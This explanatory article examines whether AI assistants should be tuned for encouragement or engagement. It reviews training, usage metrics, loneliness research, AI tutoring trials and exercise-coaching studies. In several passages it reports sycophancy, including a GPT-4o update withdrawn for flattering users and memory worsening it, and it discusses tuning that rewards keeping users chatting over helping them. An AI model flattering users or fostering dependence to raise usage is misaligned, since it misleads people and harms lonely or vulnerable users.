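# Should AI assistants be tuned for personal encouragement and engagement?

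## What does it mean to tune an assistant for encouragement or engagement?

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. General-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, help with a wide range of tasks. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are marketed as friends, partners or fictional characters. Both run on a large language model, a statistical program that produces text roughly a word at a time. The company that builds an assistant decides much about how it behaves, including how warm it sounds, how readily it agrees, and whether it gives a finished answer or asks the user to try first. Tuning means making those decisions, through training or instructions added afterwards.

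A company can tune an assistant for encouragement, meaning words or prompts that help people start, persist in or return to something they want to do. It can also tune for engagement, which has two senses that often diverge. Supporters think encouraging assistants could do people more good than faster paperwork does. Critics worry that the same tuning leads to flattery, or to a product that lonely people find hard to leave.

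### How an assistant gets its manner

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) outlines the two stages of training for non-specialists. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and the training process adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The resulting model has no settled manner. Given the sentence "I'm stuck on this essay", it might continue the complaint as easily as reply to it.

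Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The company first fine-tunes the model to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. If the example answers to discouraged students are short and kind, the model's answers will tend to be short and kind too. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

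Training pushes a model to give answers that score higher on a reward signal, and OpenAI uses several such signals at once. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, or fits the company's published rules for model behaviour, and others measure whether users like it. The weight each signal gets matters as much as what it measures. Suppose a terse reply scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for user approval, while a warm reply scores 0.8 and 0.9. With nine-tenths of the weight on correctness, the terse reply scores higher overall, by 0.86 to 0.81. With equal weights, the warm reply scores higher, by 0.85 to 0.70. A change in the weights can therefore make an assistant warmer without anyone at the company asking for warmth.

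After training, the company can still change the assistant's manner through the system prompt, a set of written instructions sent to the model with every user's message. This is quick because it needs no retraining. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, used system prompts to give ChatGPT's voice mode two personalities, one more professional and the other more responsive and expressive. In their four-week trial with 981 people, participants spent an average of 5.56 minutes a day with the professional version, 6.16 with the expressive one, and 4.35 with ordinary text chat. Those differences are small, but the researchers had told everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day, which limited how much the assistant's manner could affect the time people spent.

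Memory can make an assistant more personal. The product stores details from a user's earlier conversations and supplies them to the model later, so the assistant can ask how Tuesday's exam went. This is useful when an assistant is meant to help someone stick to a goal. But OpenAI has seen cases where memory worsened sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. It had no evidence of a broad effect.

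Before releasing a new model, OpenAI puts it through test questions, safety checks and long hands-on sessions with its own staff. Then it runs an A/B test, in which random groups of users get different versions and the company compares what they do. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer side by side, and "usage patterns". OpenAI's account does not specify which patterns, or whether more use counts in a version's favour, which would mean selecting for engagement. Good test results also don't guarantee that a version is fit for release. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, did well with test users, but OpenAI withdrew it within days for sycophancy.

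### Two kinds of engagement, and plain speed

A developer might want an assistant to finish the user's task faster. This is the aim behind most talk of AI and productivity, and it is probably the right one for a tax form or a routine email.

Another aim is to raise task engagement, the effort and attention a person gives to their own work, study or goal. The fastest way to help can undermine this aim. Someone who wants to learn to write, for example, gains little from an assistant that does the writing.

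Product engagement is how much and how often a person uses the app. A company has obvious reasons to care about it and can easily measure it, whereas it can't observe most of the effort a person puts into an essay or a training plan.

The two kinds of engagement can rise together for a while. A woman who practises Spanish with an assistant every evening is both working at her Spanish and using the app. When she gets good enough to talk to her neighbours, she stops opening it, and in the company's figures she looks the same as someone who gave up on Spanish. Similarly, a person who chats every night to avoid studying counts as just as loyal a user as one who studies every night. Engagement optimisation means choosing a model's training or a product's design because it raises product engagement. This may help people with their goals or get in the way of them, and the company cannot tell which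 from its usage figures.

### How companies measure use

Session length is the time a person spends in one sitting, and messages per user is the number of messages a person sends over some period. Fang and colleagues preferred minutes to messages because people may put several questions into one typed message but ask them one at a time aloud, so counting messages would make voice users look more active than they are.

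Daily and weekly active users are the people who use a product at least once in a given day or week. The monthly series in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts anyone who sent ChatGPT a message in the seven days before the month began. In September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. If 1,000 people sign up and 300 use the app a month later, one-month retention is 30%.

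Averages can mislead because use tends to be very uneven. Chatterji and colleagues report that in July 2025, 700 million weekly ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. But in the trial by Fang and colleagues, the lightest user averaged about one minute a day and the heaviest nearly 28, with most people near the low end. A change that barely moves the average could still matter a lot to the few heaviest users.

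Growth in use can also have more than one explanation. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. This may be because they have found more that the assistant is good for, or because they now ask it things they used to work out alone.

### One message, three answers

Take a student who writes, "I'm stuck on this essay and want to give up."

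If the developer has tuned the assistant for speed, it asks the student for the title and word limit and drafts the essay within a minute. The natural measure of success is time saved, and few answers would save more.

An assistant tuned for task engagement would leave the writing to the student. It might ask for the essay's main argument in one rough sentence, then suggest that the student skip the introduction, close the chat, and spend ten minutes on the paragraph with the best evidence. Success would mean that the student finished the essay and perhaps started the next one with less dread. Little of that appears in the app's records, so the developer would have to find out in other ways.

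Tuning for product engagement favours a reply that keeps the conversation going. The assistant sympathises, asks how the rest of the week has been, offers to talk for as long as the student likes and suggests checking in again tonight. This reply may be kind, and some students would need exactly that. But the tuning rewards messages sent and return visits, whether or not the reply helps the student with the essay.

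Real replies are harder to classify, because a question like "Where did you get stuck?" would suit an assistant tuned for either kind of engagement. A reader would need to see several conversations to tell whether the replies lead the student back to the essay or back to the chat. Encouragement can also be the wrong response, since the student may be ill or may no longer think the course is worth the trouble. Encouragement means helping with something the person wants to do, so the assistant first needs some idea of whether the student still wants to write the essay.

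### Loneliness, isolation and dependence

The worry about product engagement concerns people's lives outside the app, including loneliness and social isolation, which are easy to confuse. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines loneliness as a painful gap between the connections people want and those they have, and social isolation as an objective lack of connections, according to the Rwandan newspaper The New Times. A person can experience either one without the other, as with a lonely student in a crowded dormitory or a contented hermit. Loneliness affects one person in six worldwide, according to WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025).

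A person is emotionally dependent on an assistant when they find their need for it hard to control and feel distress when it is unavailable. Heavy use alone is not emotional dependence. A translator, for example, may use an assistant all day and feel only annoyance when it goes offline.

Researchers measure all of these mostly with questionnaires. Fang and colleagues used an eight-question version of the standard UCLA Loneliness Scale, scored from 1 to 4, and their participants began at an average of 2.22. They measured social engagement with family, friends and others on a scale from 0 to 5, where low scores suggest isolation, and the starting average was 3.23. Their dependence scale runs from 1 to 5 and covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and the sense of needing it. After a week of use, the average was 1.45, close to the bottom. They also measured "problematic use", meaning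 excessive or compulsive use that harms a person's health or social life.

These scores may not rise and fall together. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of active users of companion chatbots, found the most problematic use in two groups, "Lonely Moderate Users" and "Fulfilled Dependent Users". So a finding about dependence can't be treated as a finding about loneliness. The scores also depend on what people notice and are willing to report about themselves, which may be a particular weakness with compulsive habits.

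### What people use assistants for

Most public data on general-purpose assistants comes from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, charts use on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage for themselves. Its data files show that the work-related share of messages fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026, as Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*.

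A language model sorts a sample of one million messages a month from adults into work and non-work, and no person reads them. OpenAI's guide to the data includes the model's instructions, which are to judge whether the user's latest message seems likely to be related to "doing some work/employment". A request to rewrite a complaint to a personnel department counts as work, and a question about whether ice reduces pimples does not. The student's essay would most likely count as non-work. The data leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they understate work use.

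Work's share of ChatGPT messages fell even though people sent more work messages. In the earlier figures from Chatterji and colleagues, work messages more than tripled between June 2024 and June 2025, from 213 million to 716 million a day, while non-work messages grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion. The shift came mostly from existing users changing what they asked for, and less from new kinds of people signing up.

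The topics have changed as well. These shares of all messages are from Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*:

| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help (programming, maths, data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |

Looking things up accounts for about another fifth, according to Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). Practical guidance, now the largest topic, includes how-to advice, tutoring, creative ideas, and questions about health, fitness and self-care. Tutoring and teaching alone made up about a tenth of messages in the 2025 study. Encouragement has the most room to matter in practical guidance, because much of it is help with things that people must then do themselves, such as following a running plan.

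Openly emotional use looks small by comparison. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, and games and role play at 0.4%. A well-known ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders placed therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI, but they suspect, probably rightly, that the online posts behind it were unrepresentative. Still, at June 2025 volume, 1.9% is about 50 million messages a day. The label also depends on what a message is mainly about, so if a student close to despair over an essay asks for help with the second paragraph, the message may well be counted as writing.

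## Why use AI to encourage people and not only to speed up their work?

People usually justify using AI by the hours it saves. Supporters of encouragement point to people who have help within reach and don't use it, and argue that motivation often limits what people achieve more than access to help does. Faster help does nothing for someone who hasn't started, and it may make the next piece of work feel duller. An AI assistant can also talk to each person about their own goal for very little money. If all of this is true, an assistant that encourages people could do good that one designed only for speed would not.

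Much of the evidence comes from schools, because researchers there can count minutes of practice and compare test scores. It only partly applies to adults.

### Help that people don't use

In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), Robinson, Gormley and colleagues from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative offered an AI reading tutor to 355 pupils in grades 1 to 5, roughly ages six to eleven, in two American school districts. They randomly assigned pupils to use it alone or with a human helper. One district ran the sessions after school with programme staff as helpers, while the other ran them during the school day with middle school pupils as helpers. Pupils in both districts were meant to have at least two half-hour sessions a week.

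Among the children left to use the tutor on their own, 39% in the after-school district and 47% in the school-day district never opened it. Including those children, average use was about two minutes a week in the after-school district and five minutes in the school-day district. The children who used it tended to be the ones already doing better.

The helpers did no teaching. They began each session with a ten-minute chat, kept the group going, fixed technical problems and ended with a few minutes of reflection, which left about 15 minutes for the tutoring software. Pupils with a helper still used it more. The gain was about one minute a week in the after-school district, which was not statistically significant, and 4.4 minutes in the other. They also read 71% and 80% more stories in the two districts. But the software's provider recommends 30 minutes of use a week, and reading scores did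 not improve.

So access was not enough for these children. It is less clear that they lacked motivation, since a six-year-old has limited control over how an after-school hour goes, and the helpers made a clear difference at some sites and almost none at others. The result also weakens the case for encouragement, because these children had a person in the room whose job was to encourage them, and this added only a few minutes.

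Older pupils have also shown little interest in Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Sal Khan, the organisation's founder, predicted in 2023 that AI would transform education. In an April 2026 interview with Chalkbeat, *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he called the tutor "a non-event" for many students, who "just didn't use it much". He compared it to a teacher who sits at the back of the classroom and waits for pupils to come over. In August he told Chalkbeat that the experience had highlighted "how much motivation matters".

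*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that pupils made little use of an AI tutor. Over two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned whole grades to practise on Khan Academy during daily catch-up maths lessons, with the AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. In the second year, 96% of pupils messaged the tutor at least once, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to the tutor's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, and replies such as "idk".

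Maths scores rose by 1.3 national percentile ranks a term, but earlier research suggests that the same amount of practice without the AI would have raised them about as much. The extra half hour of practice a week probably helped, and pupils did it because it was on the timetable. A timetable can get people to practise even when they aren't motivated, at least while someone else controls their day.

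The silence has other possible explanations. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, told Chalkbeat that students aren't good at asking questions. A pupil who can't tell what they have misunderstood won't know what to ask, however keen they are. Khan later wrote, in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, that the "non-event" remark concerned only the first version, and that the redesigned tutor now prompts pupils to explain their thinking. These prompts may work better than an earlier, simpler change. Khan Academy made the tutor's chat window open by default in January 2026, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it.

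One AI tutor has done better at getting pupils to practise. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes how 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona used Goblins, a maths tutor. Teachers chose the problems, and pupils could talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Half of the pupils solved at least two problems a week over the school year, though only 6% met the stricter standard of half an hour a week. The rule of thumb for educational software is that about 5% of pupils use a product as recommended. Regular users scored higher in maths, but they may have been keener to begin with.

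Adults had picked the work for all these pupils, and a child who types "idk" under a fractions problem may not want to do it. Sometimes the remedy is to give pupils better work. The 74's *Schools have a motivation problem. AI is making it impossible to ignore* (2026) describes how Alex Campbell, a Tennessee sociology teacher, asked a class to investigate a series of unsolved murders and warned them it would be their hardest course. The students didn't need a chatbot's encouragement to track down an FBI profiler, interview a victim's brother and build timelines from old case files.

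The school trials provide good evidence that access to help is often not enough. They provide much less evidence about whether encouragement would help an adult with a half-finished running plan, who, unlike the students, has already chosen the goal and may be more likely to benefit.

### What speed can cost

Some experiments suggest that fast help from AI slightly changes how willing people are to work, at least for a while. If it only saved time, a developer could tune for speed and leave motivation to others.

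In four studies with more than 3,500 participants, people did office tasks such as writing emails and brainstorming, with or without generative AI, and then did a different task without it. *Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*, the researchers' summary, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports that AI improved the work people did with it. On the next task, those who had used AI reported on average an 11% drop in intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the work for its own sake, and a 20% rise in boredom. People who had worked without AI throughout stayed about the same. The researchers attribute this to AI taking over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the parts that make it interesting. Because participants only reported how they felt after switching tasks, the results can't show whether the feeling lasts or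 leads anyone to work less.

Giving up is easier to observe than boredom. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people 12 fraction problems and gave some of those people an AI assistant that already had the solutions. Everyone then got three more problems without help. People could skip any problem without penalty. On the last three, those who had used the assistant solved 57% and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

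Part of that gap probably came from a flaw in the design. The researchers dropped anyone who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with the assistant could copy its answers and stay in. A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the group without AI. It skipped 10%, compared with 7%, but that difference could be due to chance.

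People in the second experiment also reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mostly asked for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations skipped 5%. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested to start with, although the groups had performed similarly on the earlier test. Still, one would expect this pattern if finishing the work for people does more harm than helping them through it.

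A trial in Tennessee tested whether AI could help pupils by slowing them down. According to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, researchers randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle schoolers to one of four versions of a 50-minute fractions session. Some versions had an AI tutor that walked pupils through their mistakes, and some had a rule that pupils who made a mistake must correctly answer three questions in a row on the same skill before moving on. Pupils with both the tutor and the rule spent the most time on each question. A week later, they scored about 3 percentage points higher than pupils with conventional software.

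That gain was small and appeared mainly on the easiest questions. Low and the study's leader, Oreopoulos, call the effect of the AI help on the later test small and imprecise. The software also forced pupils to slow down, which an assistant that only encourages adults to take more care can't do.

Employees may fill the time AI saves them with more work. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, of the Haas School of Business at UC Berkeley, studied a 200-person technology company over eight months through observation and more than 40 interviews. Employees with AI tools took on tasks that would once have been someone else's. They sent prompts at lunch and in the evening and kept several jobs running at once, often without being asked. In an interview with Laura Counts, Ye said that people described momentum while using the tools, but that some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch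 off when they looked back on their work as a whole.

The study covered one company and had no comparison group, and technology workers may be unusually eager to try new tools. But it complicates the case for encouragement as well as the case for speed. The workers were already motivated. AI made it easy to start projects, so they started more than they could comfortably handle, and an assistant that cheered on each new one would probably have made this worse. An assistant can encourage some people who are working in the evening by telling them that the rest can wait.

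### Encouragement fitted to each person

A good human tutor or coach notices where someone is stuck and responds to that person, but this is expensive. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that intensive tutoring costs several thousand dollars per pupil per year, compared with roughly $15 for the Khan Academy programme they studied. Each extra reply from an AI tutor costs close to nothing. However, the $15 excludes the time the school had already set aside and the adult it had put in the room, both of which helped get pupils to practise.

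Psychologists usually explain why personal encouragement might work with self-determination theory. It holds that people have three basic psychological needs, and that meeting them supports intrinsic motivation:

- Autonomy is the sense that one is acting by one's own choice.
- Competence is the sense that one can do the thing.
- Relatedness is the sense of connection with others. In a classroom, as Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, explain, it includes feeling that another person sees and values one's efforts.

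An assistant could support the autonomy of the student who is stuck on an essay by asking which part they would rather work on, and their competence by pointing out which sentence works and why. Both require some knowledge of the student and the essay, unlike a stock "You've got this!" The theory also suggests that writing the essay for the student could reduce their motivation, because it removes both the choices and the proof that the student could make them.

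The theory fits some of the data. An educational psychologist at the University of Alabama, writing in Stuff, describes a forthcoming analysis of 71 studies in which generative AI tools had moderate positive effects on students' motivation and engagement. The effects were larger when students used the tools regularly, had guidance from teachers and kept control over how they used the tools. Tools built for feedback or tutoring did better than those that only produced content.

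This seems to conflict with the studies of office tasks, but the two may have measured motivation at different times. A student can feel more motivated while using a good tool and less motivated once it is gone. The analysis also rests on weak studies. More than 50 of the 71 used no clear theory of motivation, and the reviewers judged the methods of some to be poor. Because the analysis averages over so many kinds of tool, it doesn't isolate the effect of encouragement. Trials of AI-written messages are better evidence of that effect.

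Of the three needs, relatedness looks the hardest for a machine to meet, and critics of AI tutoring have concentrated on it.

### Whose regard counts

Arnett (2025), in *AI can personalize learning. It can't make students care*, starts from *10 to 25*, psychologist David Yeager's book on what motivates young people of those ages. Yeager argues that adolescents are wired to seek status and respect. Arnett, a researcher at the Clayton Christensen Institute, applies this to school. A teenager who is listless in geometry may spend hours on a skateboard trick because the trick earns the respect of people whose opinion matters to the teenager, and geometry usually doesn't.

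Arnett then argues that respect is worth earning because it is scarce. People have limited time and attention, so when a coach picks someone for a team or a friend turns up to watch, it shows that person they matter, because the coach or friend could have spent the afternoon on someone else. An AI assistant is available all day and supports everyone. It gives up nothing by approving of someone, so its approval can't show that the person matters. On this view, a warmer or cleverer model would not help, because the problem is that the praise comes from an AI.

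Anderson and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion in *The AI-Tutor Revolution That Wasn't*, a 2026 article for The Atlantic about how to motivate students to accept "the discomfort of learning something new". According to a summary in Lara Translate's *AI Can't Fix the Student-Motivation Problem*, they argue that this motivation comes mostly from other people. Children work to impress a teacher or keep up with friends, and seeing classmates struggle helps them too. Ron Ferguson of Harvard, whose research they cite, found that teachers who get pupils to work hard make each one feel that their success matters.

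Morris and Maes put part of this objection to a direct test. They gave 148 adults an online coding tutorial, with feedback at four points. An AI model wrote all the feedback, following the same instructions on tone and content. The researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human teaching assistant, and made both groups wait a minute for it. (A third group got AI feedback almost at once.)

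People who believed a human had read their code spent about 28% more time on the task, according to Morris's newsletter post *The Motivation Ceiling*. They also reported more interest in the work itself, which fits the idea of relatedness better than a fear of being judged. They did not rate the feedback as more useful or feel more watched. The main result narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold for testing several outcomes at once, so it needs repeating.

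Nearly half of the participants who were told they had heard from a human did not believe it. They spent less time on the task and wrote simpler code than people who knew they were dealing with an AI. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that trying to solve the problem by making an assistant seem more like a person could backfire.

The trial supports one of Arnett's points, that the same words seem to motivate people more when they think the words come from a person. It can't show that encouragement from an AI is worthless, because everyone in it received feedback, which left no group without feedback for comparison.

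The argument from scarcity explains why an assistant can't give someone status, but people also stall for plainer reasons. They don't know where to begin, or they miss a week and feel foolish about going back. An assistant could help with either, as a good training plan does, even if its good opinion counts for nothing. People may even find it easier to admit the missed week to an assistant, because its respect isn't at stake. Many adults also have no coach or teacher to impress, so without a chatbot's encouragement they may get none.

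Adding a person doesn't always work either, as the helpers in the Stanford trials found. They may have been the wrong people. A seven-year-old doesn't necessarily want to earn the approval of a staff member looking after several children at once, or of an older pupil they hardly know.

### Helping people encourage each other

One can agree with Arnett that the most powerful encouragement comes from people and still give AI a supporting role. In *The Open Thing*, Sheahan, a teacher, describes a classroom tool that reads pupils' work as it arrives, gives a quick first response and shows the teacher who is struggling and who is merely complying. Sheahan doesn't trust the tool with the relationship between teacher and pupil. It is meant to free enough of the teacher's attention to sit with the pupil who has written one sentence in twenty minutes. Khan now similarly argues that an AI tutor can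 handle the detailed feedback while the teacher works on motivating a discouraged student.

The same approach could work outside school. An assistant might suggest that the runner invite a friend along on Sunday. Or, with the runner's permission, it might tell a coach about two missed sessions. The friend's time is scarce, and Arnett thinks that kind of scarcity matters.

Some evidence suggests that AI can make human helpers better at their job. Oreopoulos and Low report that *Tutor CoPilot*, which gives human tutors suggestions during live lessons, raised the share of pupils who mastered a topic by four percentage points in a randomised trial. The least experienced tutors gained most. The 74's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors* presents this approach as more promising than replacing tutors with AI. But the suggestions were about how to teach, so the trial doesn't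 show that AI can make people better at encouraging others.

This approach gives up much of the low cost that made AI attractive, because it needs a teacher, coach or friend with time to spare. People who have nobody to ask benefit least. It also depends on that person really taking part. If an assistant drafts the coach's message and the runner suspects it, the coding trial suggests that the message could work less well than one openly from an AI. It is probably safer for the assistant to tell the coach about the missed sessions and let them decide what to write.

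## Does encouragement from an AI change what people do?

If an assistant messages a runner every morning about her training plan, she might like the messages, open the app more often, run more, or finish the race she signed up for. These outcomes need to be measured separately, because a message can improve one without improving the others. In the trials so far, people tend to like encouragement written by a language model, and in the one trial that logged app use, they spent far more time in the app. Encouragement has a smaller and less certain effect on the behavior it is meant to change, and few researchers have followed people long enough to see whether they reached their goals.

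Several of the trials report results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If *d* is 0.33, about 63% of people in the higher-scoring group score above the other group's average.

### How an algorithm picks a message and a model words it

Many of the trials are about walking, because phones and watches count steps automatically. A system that encourages people to walk has to decide what kind of message to send and how to word it. A contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning, can choose the kind of message, and a language model can then word it. The name comes from one-armed bandits, or slot machines, because a gambler facing a row of them has to balance trying each machine against playing the one that has paid best so far. The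 algorithm is "contextual" because it also uses information about the person's circumstances.

Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, combined the two in a trial with 54 people, mostly young adults at a university, who could receive one message a day for 28 days. The combined system worked like this:

1. The participant rates things such as their confidence about exercising, and writes a few lines about their day.
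2. For each of four kinds of message, the bandit estimates what rating the participant would give it. The four kinds stress the benefits of walking, stress the costs of not walking, compare the person with others, or ask the person to look back on their own activity.
3. The bandit draws one value at random from the plausible range for each kind and picks the kind with the highest draw.
4. The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, receives the chosen kind along with the participant's answers, and writes the message.
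5. The participant rates the message from 1 to 5, and the bandit updates its estimates.

The random draw keeps the bandit from settling on one kind of message too early. Suppose it estimates a rating of 3.7 for messages about benefits, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 3.1 for comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.5 because few have been sent. If those were the only two kinds, it would still send a comparison about one day in eight. As ratings come in, the estimates become more certain and it sends the lower-rated kind less often.

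The bandit in this trial was less personal than its name suggests. Song and colleagues model the expected rating of a message of kind *a* as *Xβ* + *γₐ*, where *X* is the person's circumstances that day, *β* is the weight on each circumstance, and *γₐ* is how well that kind of message does in general. The term *Xβ* is the same for all four kinds, so it can't change which kind has the highest expected rating. The bandit also pooled everyone's ratings. It could learn which kind of message the group liked best, but not that competitive people enjoy comparisons, so only the language model could respond to the individual.

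The ratings fit that reading. Each day the researchers randomly picked one of five ways to produce the message, which let them compare the methods within the same people:

| How the system chose the kind of message | Who worded it | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Psychologists, in advance | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Psychologists, in advance | 2.76 |
| Language model | Language model | 3.79 |
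| Language model, with the person's recent history | Language model | 3.89 |
| Bandit | Language model | 3.79 |

The language model's wording accounted for about a point, and the bandit's choices made no detectable difference. Some of the wording's effect may have come from length, since the model's messages were longer than the short ready-made ones. It is also unclear whether anyone became more motivated to exercise. Only 28 people completed matching motivation surveys before and after, the second survey fell during final exams, and the changes were small and mixed. Everyone had also received a mixture of all five methods, so the surveys couldn't have shown which one worked.

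Interviews with nine of the participants help explain the ratings. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that people expected replies in proportion to what they had written. Someone who wrote about the death of a close relative and got a stock reply felt ignored. The study asked people to confide in the system every day, which probably made stock replies seem worse than they would as ordinary reminders.

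### Do the messages get people walking?

A much larger trial, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), measured steps. It randomly assigned 13,463 American users of Google's Fitbit app to one of four groups for 60 days. One group got no extra messages. The others got one message a day from a library of about 155, most of them written by behavioural scientists and some drafted by a language model and checked by experts. In one of these groups, the system chose the message and the time of day at random. In another, it favoured messages about whatever a survey at the start suggested was holding the person back. In the third, a contextual bandit chose, and it learned from how much people walked in the following 24 hours, whereas Song's bandit had learned from how much people liked the message.

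Lee and colleagues could analyse data from 7,711 people, who had averaged 5,618 steps a day before the trial. In the first month, the bandit group's daily steps rose by 296 more than those of people who got no messages, and by 218 more than those of people who got random messages. In the second month, these differences shrank to 210 and 147 steps. None of the four comparisons the researchers had planned for the second month showed a statistically significant difference. The 210-step difference between the bandit group and people who got no messages was significant, but the methods section does not list it among the four planned comparisons. It is about 4% of what people walked before the trial, or a *d* of roughly 0.1.

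People who got no extra messages also walked about 390 more steps a day in the first month than before the trial, a rise larger than the difference between them and the bandit group. Spring weather may have helped, and people who sign up for a walking study may be ready to walk more anyway. A before-and-after figure from an encouragement app is therefore weak evidence that the app works unless there is a comparison group.

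The exit survey shows why users' opinions of a service should be treated with caution. Among respondents who had received no messages, 49% said they would recommend the messages to friends or family, and 11% rated the customisation favourably. The figures for the bandit group were higher, at 78% and 37%, but part of any such score seems to be general goodwill.

An earlier trial found a larger effect in people with more to gain. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression over 24 weeks. Daily steps rose by an estimated 19% among people for whom a bandit algorithm chose text messages from a pre-written bank, compared with 1.6% among those who got random messages from the same bank and 3.9% among those who got only a weekly question about their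 mood.

The bandit could also choose to send no motivational text, which it did about 9% of the time, compared with 24% for random selection. People in the bandit group therefore got more messages as well as different ones, and the trial can't separate the effect of the number of messages from the effect of their content. The researchers had also planned for 276 participants, and a small trial that finds a large effect often overestimates it.

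The gains may not last, either. In HeartSteps, a six-week trial described in *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, activity prompts raised average step counts by 24% compared with no prompt. The increase came mainly near the start, perhaps because people get used to being encouraged.

### Bloom, an exercise app with an AI coach

A coach does more than send a daily message. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) built something closer to a coach and tested it for four weeks with 54 people who were not very active and were at least considering a change.

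Bloom is an iPhone app whose coach, a cartoon bee called Beebo, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It follows a Stanford University counselling programme that normally takes place by phone. In an opening conversation, Beebo asks why the user wants to be active, what they have tried and what gets in the way. It then proposes a plan for the week that the user can change, such as a 20-minute walk at 8 am on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. As the user completes activities, a flower grows on the phone's lock screen. Beebo sends notifications every morning and evening and after each planned activity. Each week it reviews progress, praises what went well and suggests doing slightly more or making the plan easier.

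To produce a reply, the system first prompts the model to pick a strategy from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out people's own reasons for changing. This might be asking an open question or giving advice with permission. A second prompt then turns the strategy into a reply. Summaries of past conversations let Beebo refer back to them. Five safety checks look for problems such as encouraging an injured person to keep going, and the system rewrites any reply that fails.

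The comparison group used the same app without the language model. They had the same flower, activity tracking and notification schedule, but their notifications came from templates. They answered the same questions about their reasons and obstacles in a text box, and built their own plans from a menu. This was a demanding comparison because the simpler app already had most of the features that earlier research had found useful.

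| Outcome | With the AI coach (26 people) | Without it (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How human-like the interactions felt, at the end (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Time in the app on the last day | 146 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Belief that one's current activity is good for one's health (change on a 5-point scale) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Satisfaction with one's activity (change on a 5-point scale) | +1.4 | +1.0 |
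| Confidence in one's ability to exercise (change) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Share of planned activity completed | 87% | 83% |
| People getting 150 minutes of activity a week, before and during the study | 31%, then 74% | 41%, then 71% |

People with the coach rated its advice and support as more personal. In interviews, they said they were kinder to themselves after a missed day and counted gardening as exercise. The researchers did not run significance tests on the survey answers, so the differences in mindset are only suggestive.

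Both groups became much more active, with participants walking an average of 1,680 more steps a day than before the study (*d* = 0.75). People with the coach gained about 690 fewer steps a day than people without it, though their activity held up slightly better from week to week. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Jörke and colleagues say they would have needed hundreds of people to detect effects of this size. The result is compatible with either a modest benefit or a modest harm from the coach. Much of the rise in both groups may have come from being in a study, since the researchers paid participants at least $126 and checked that they were taking part, and there was no comparison group without an app.

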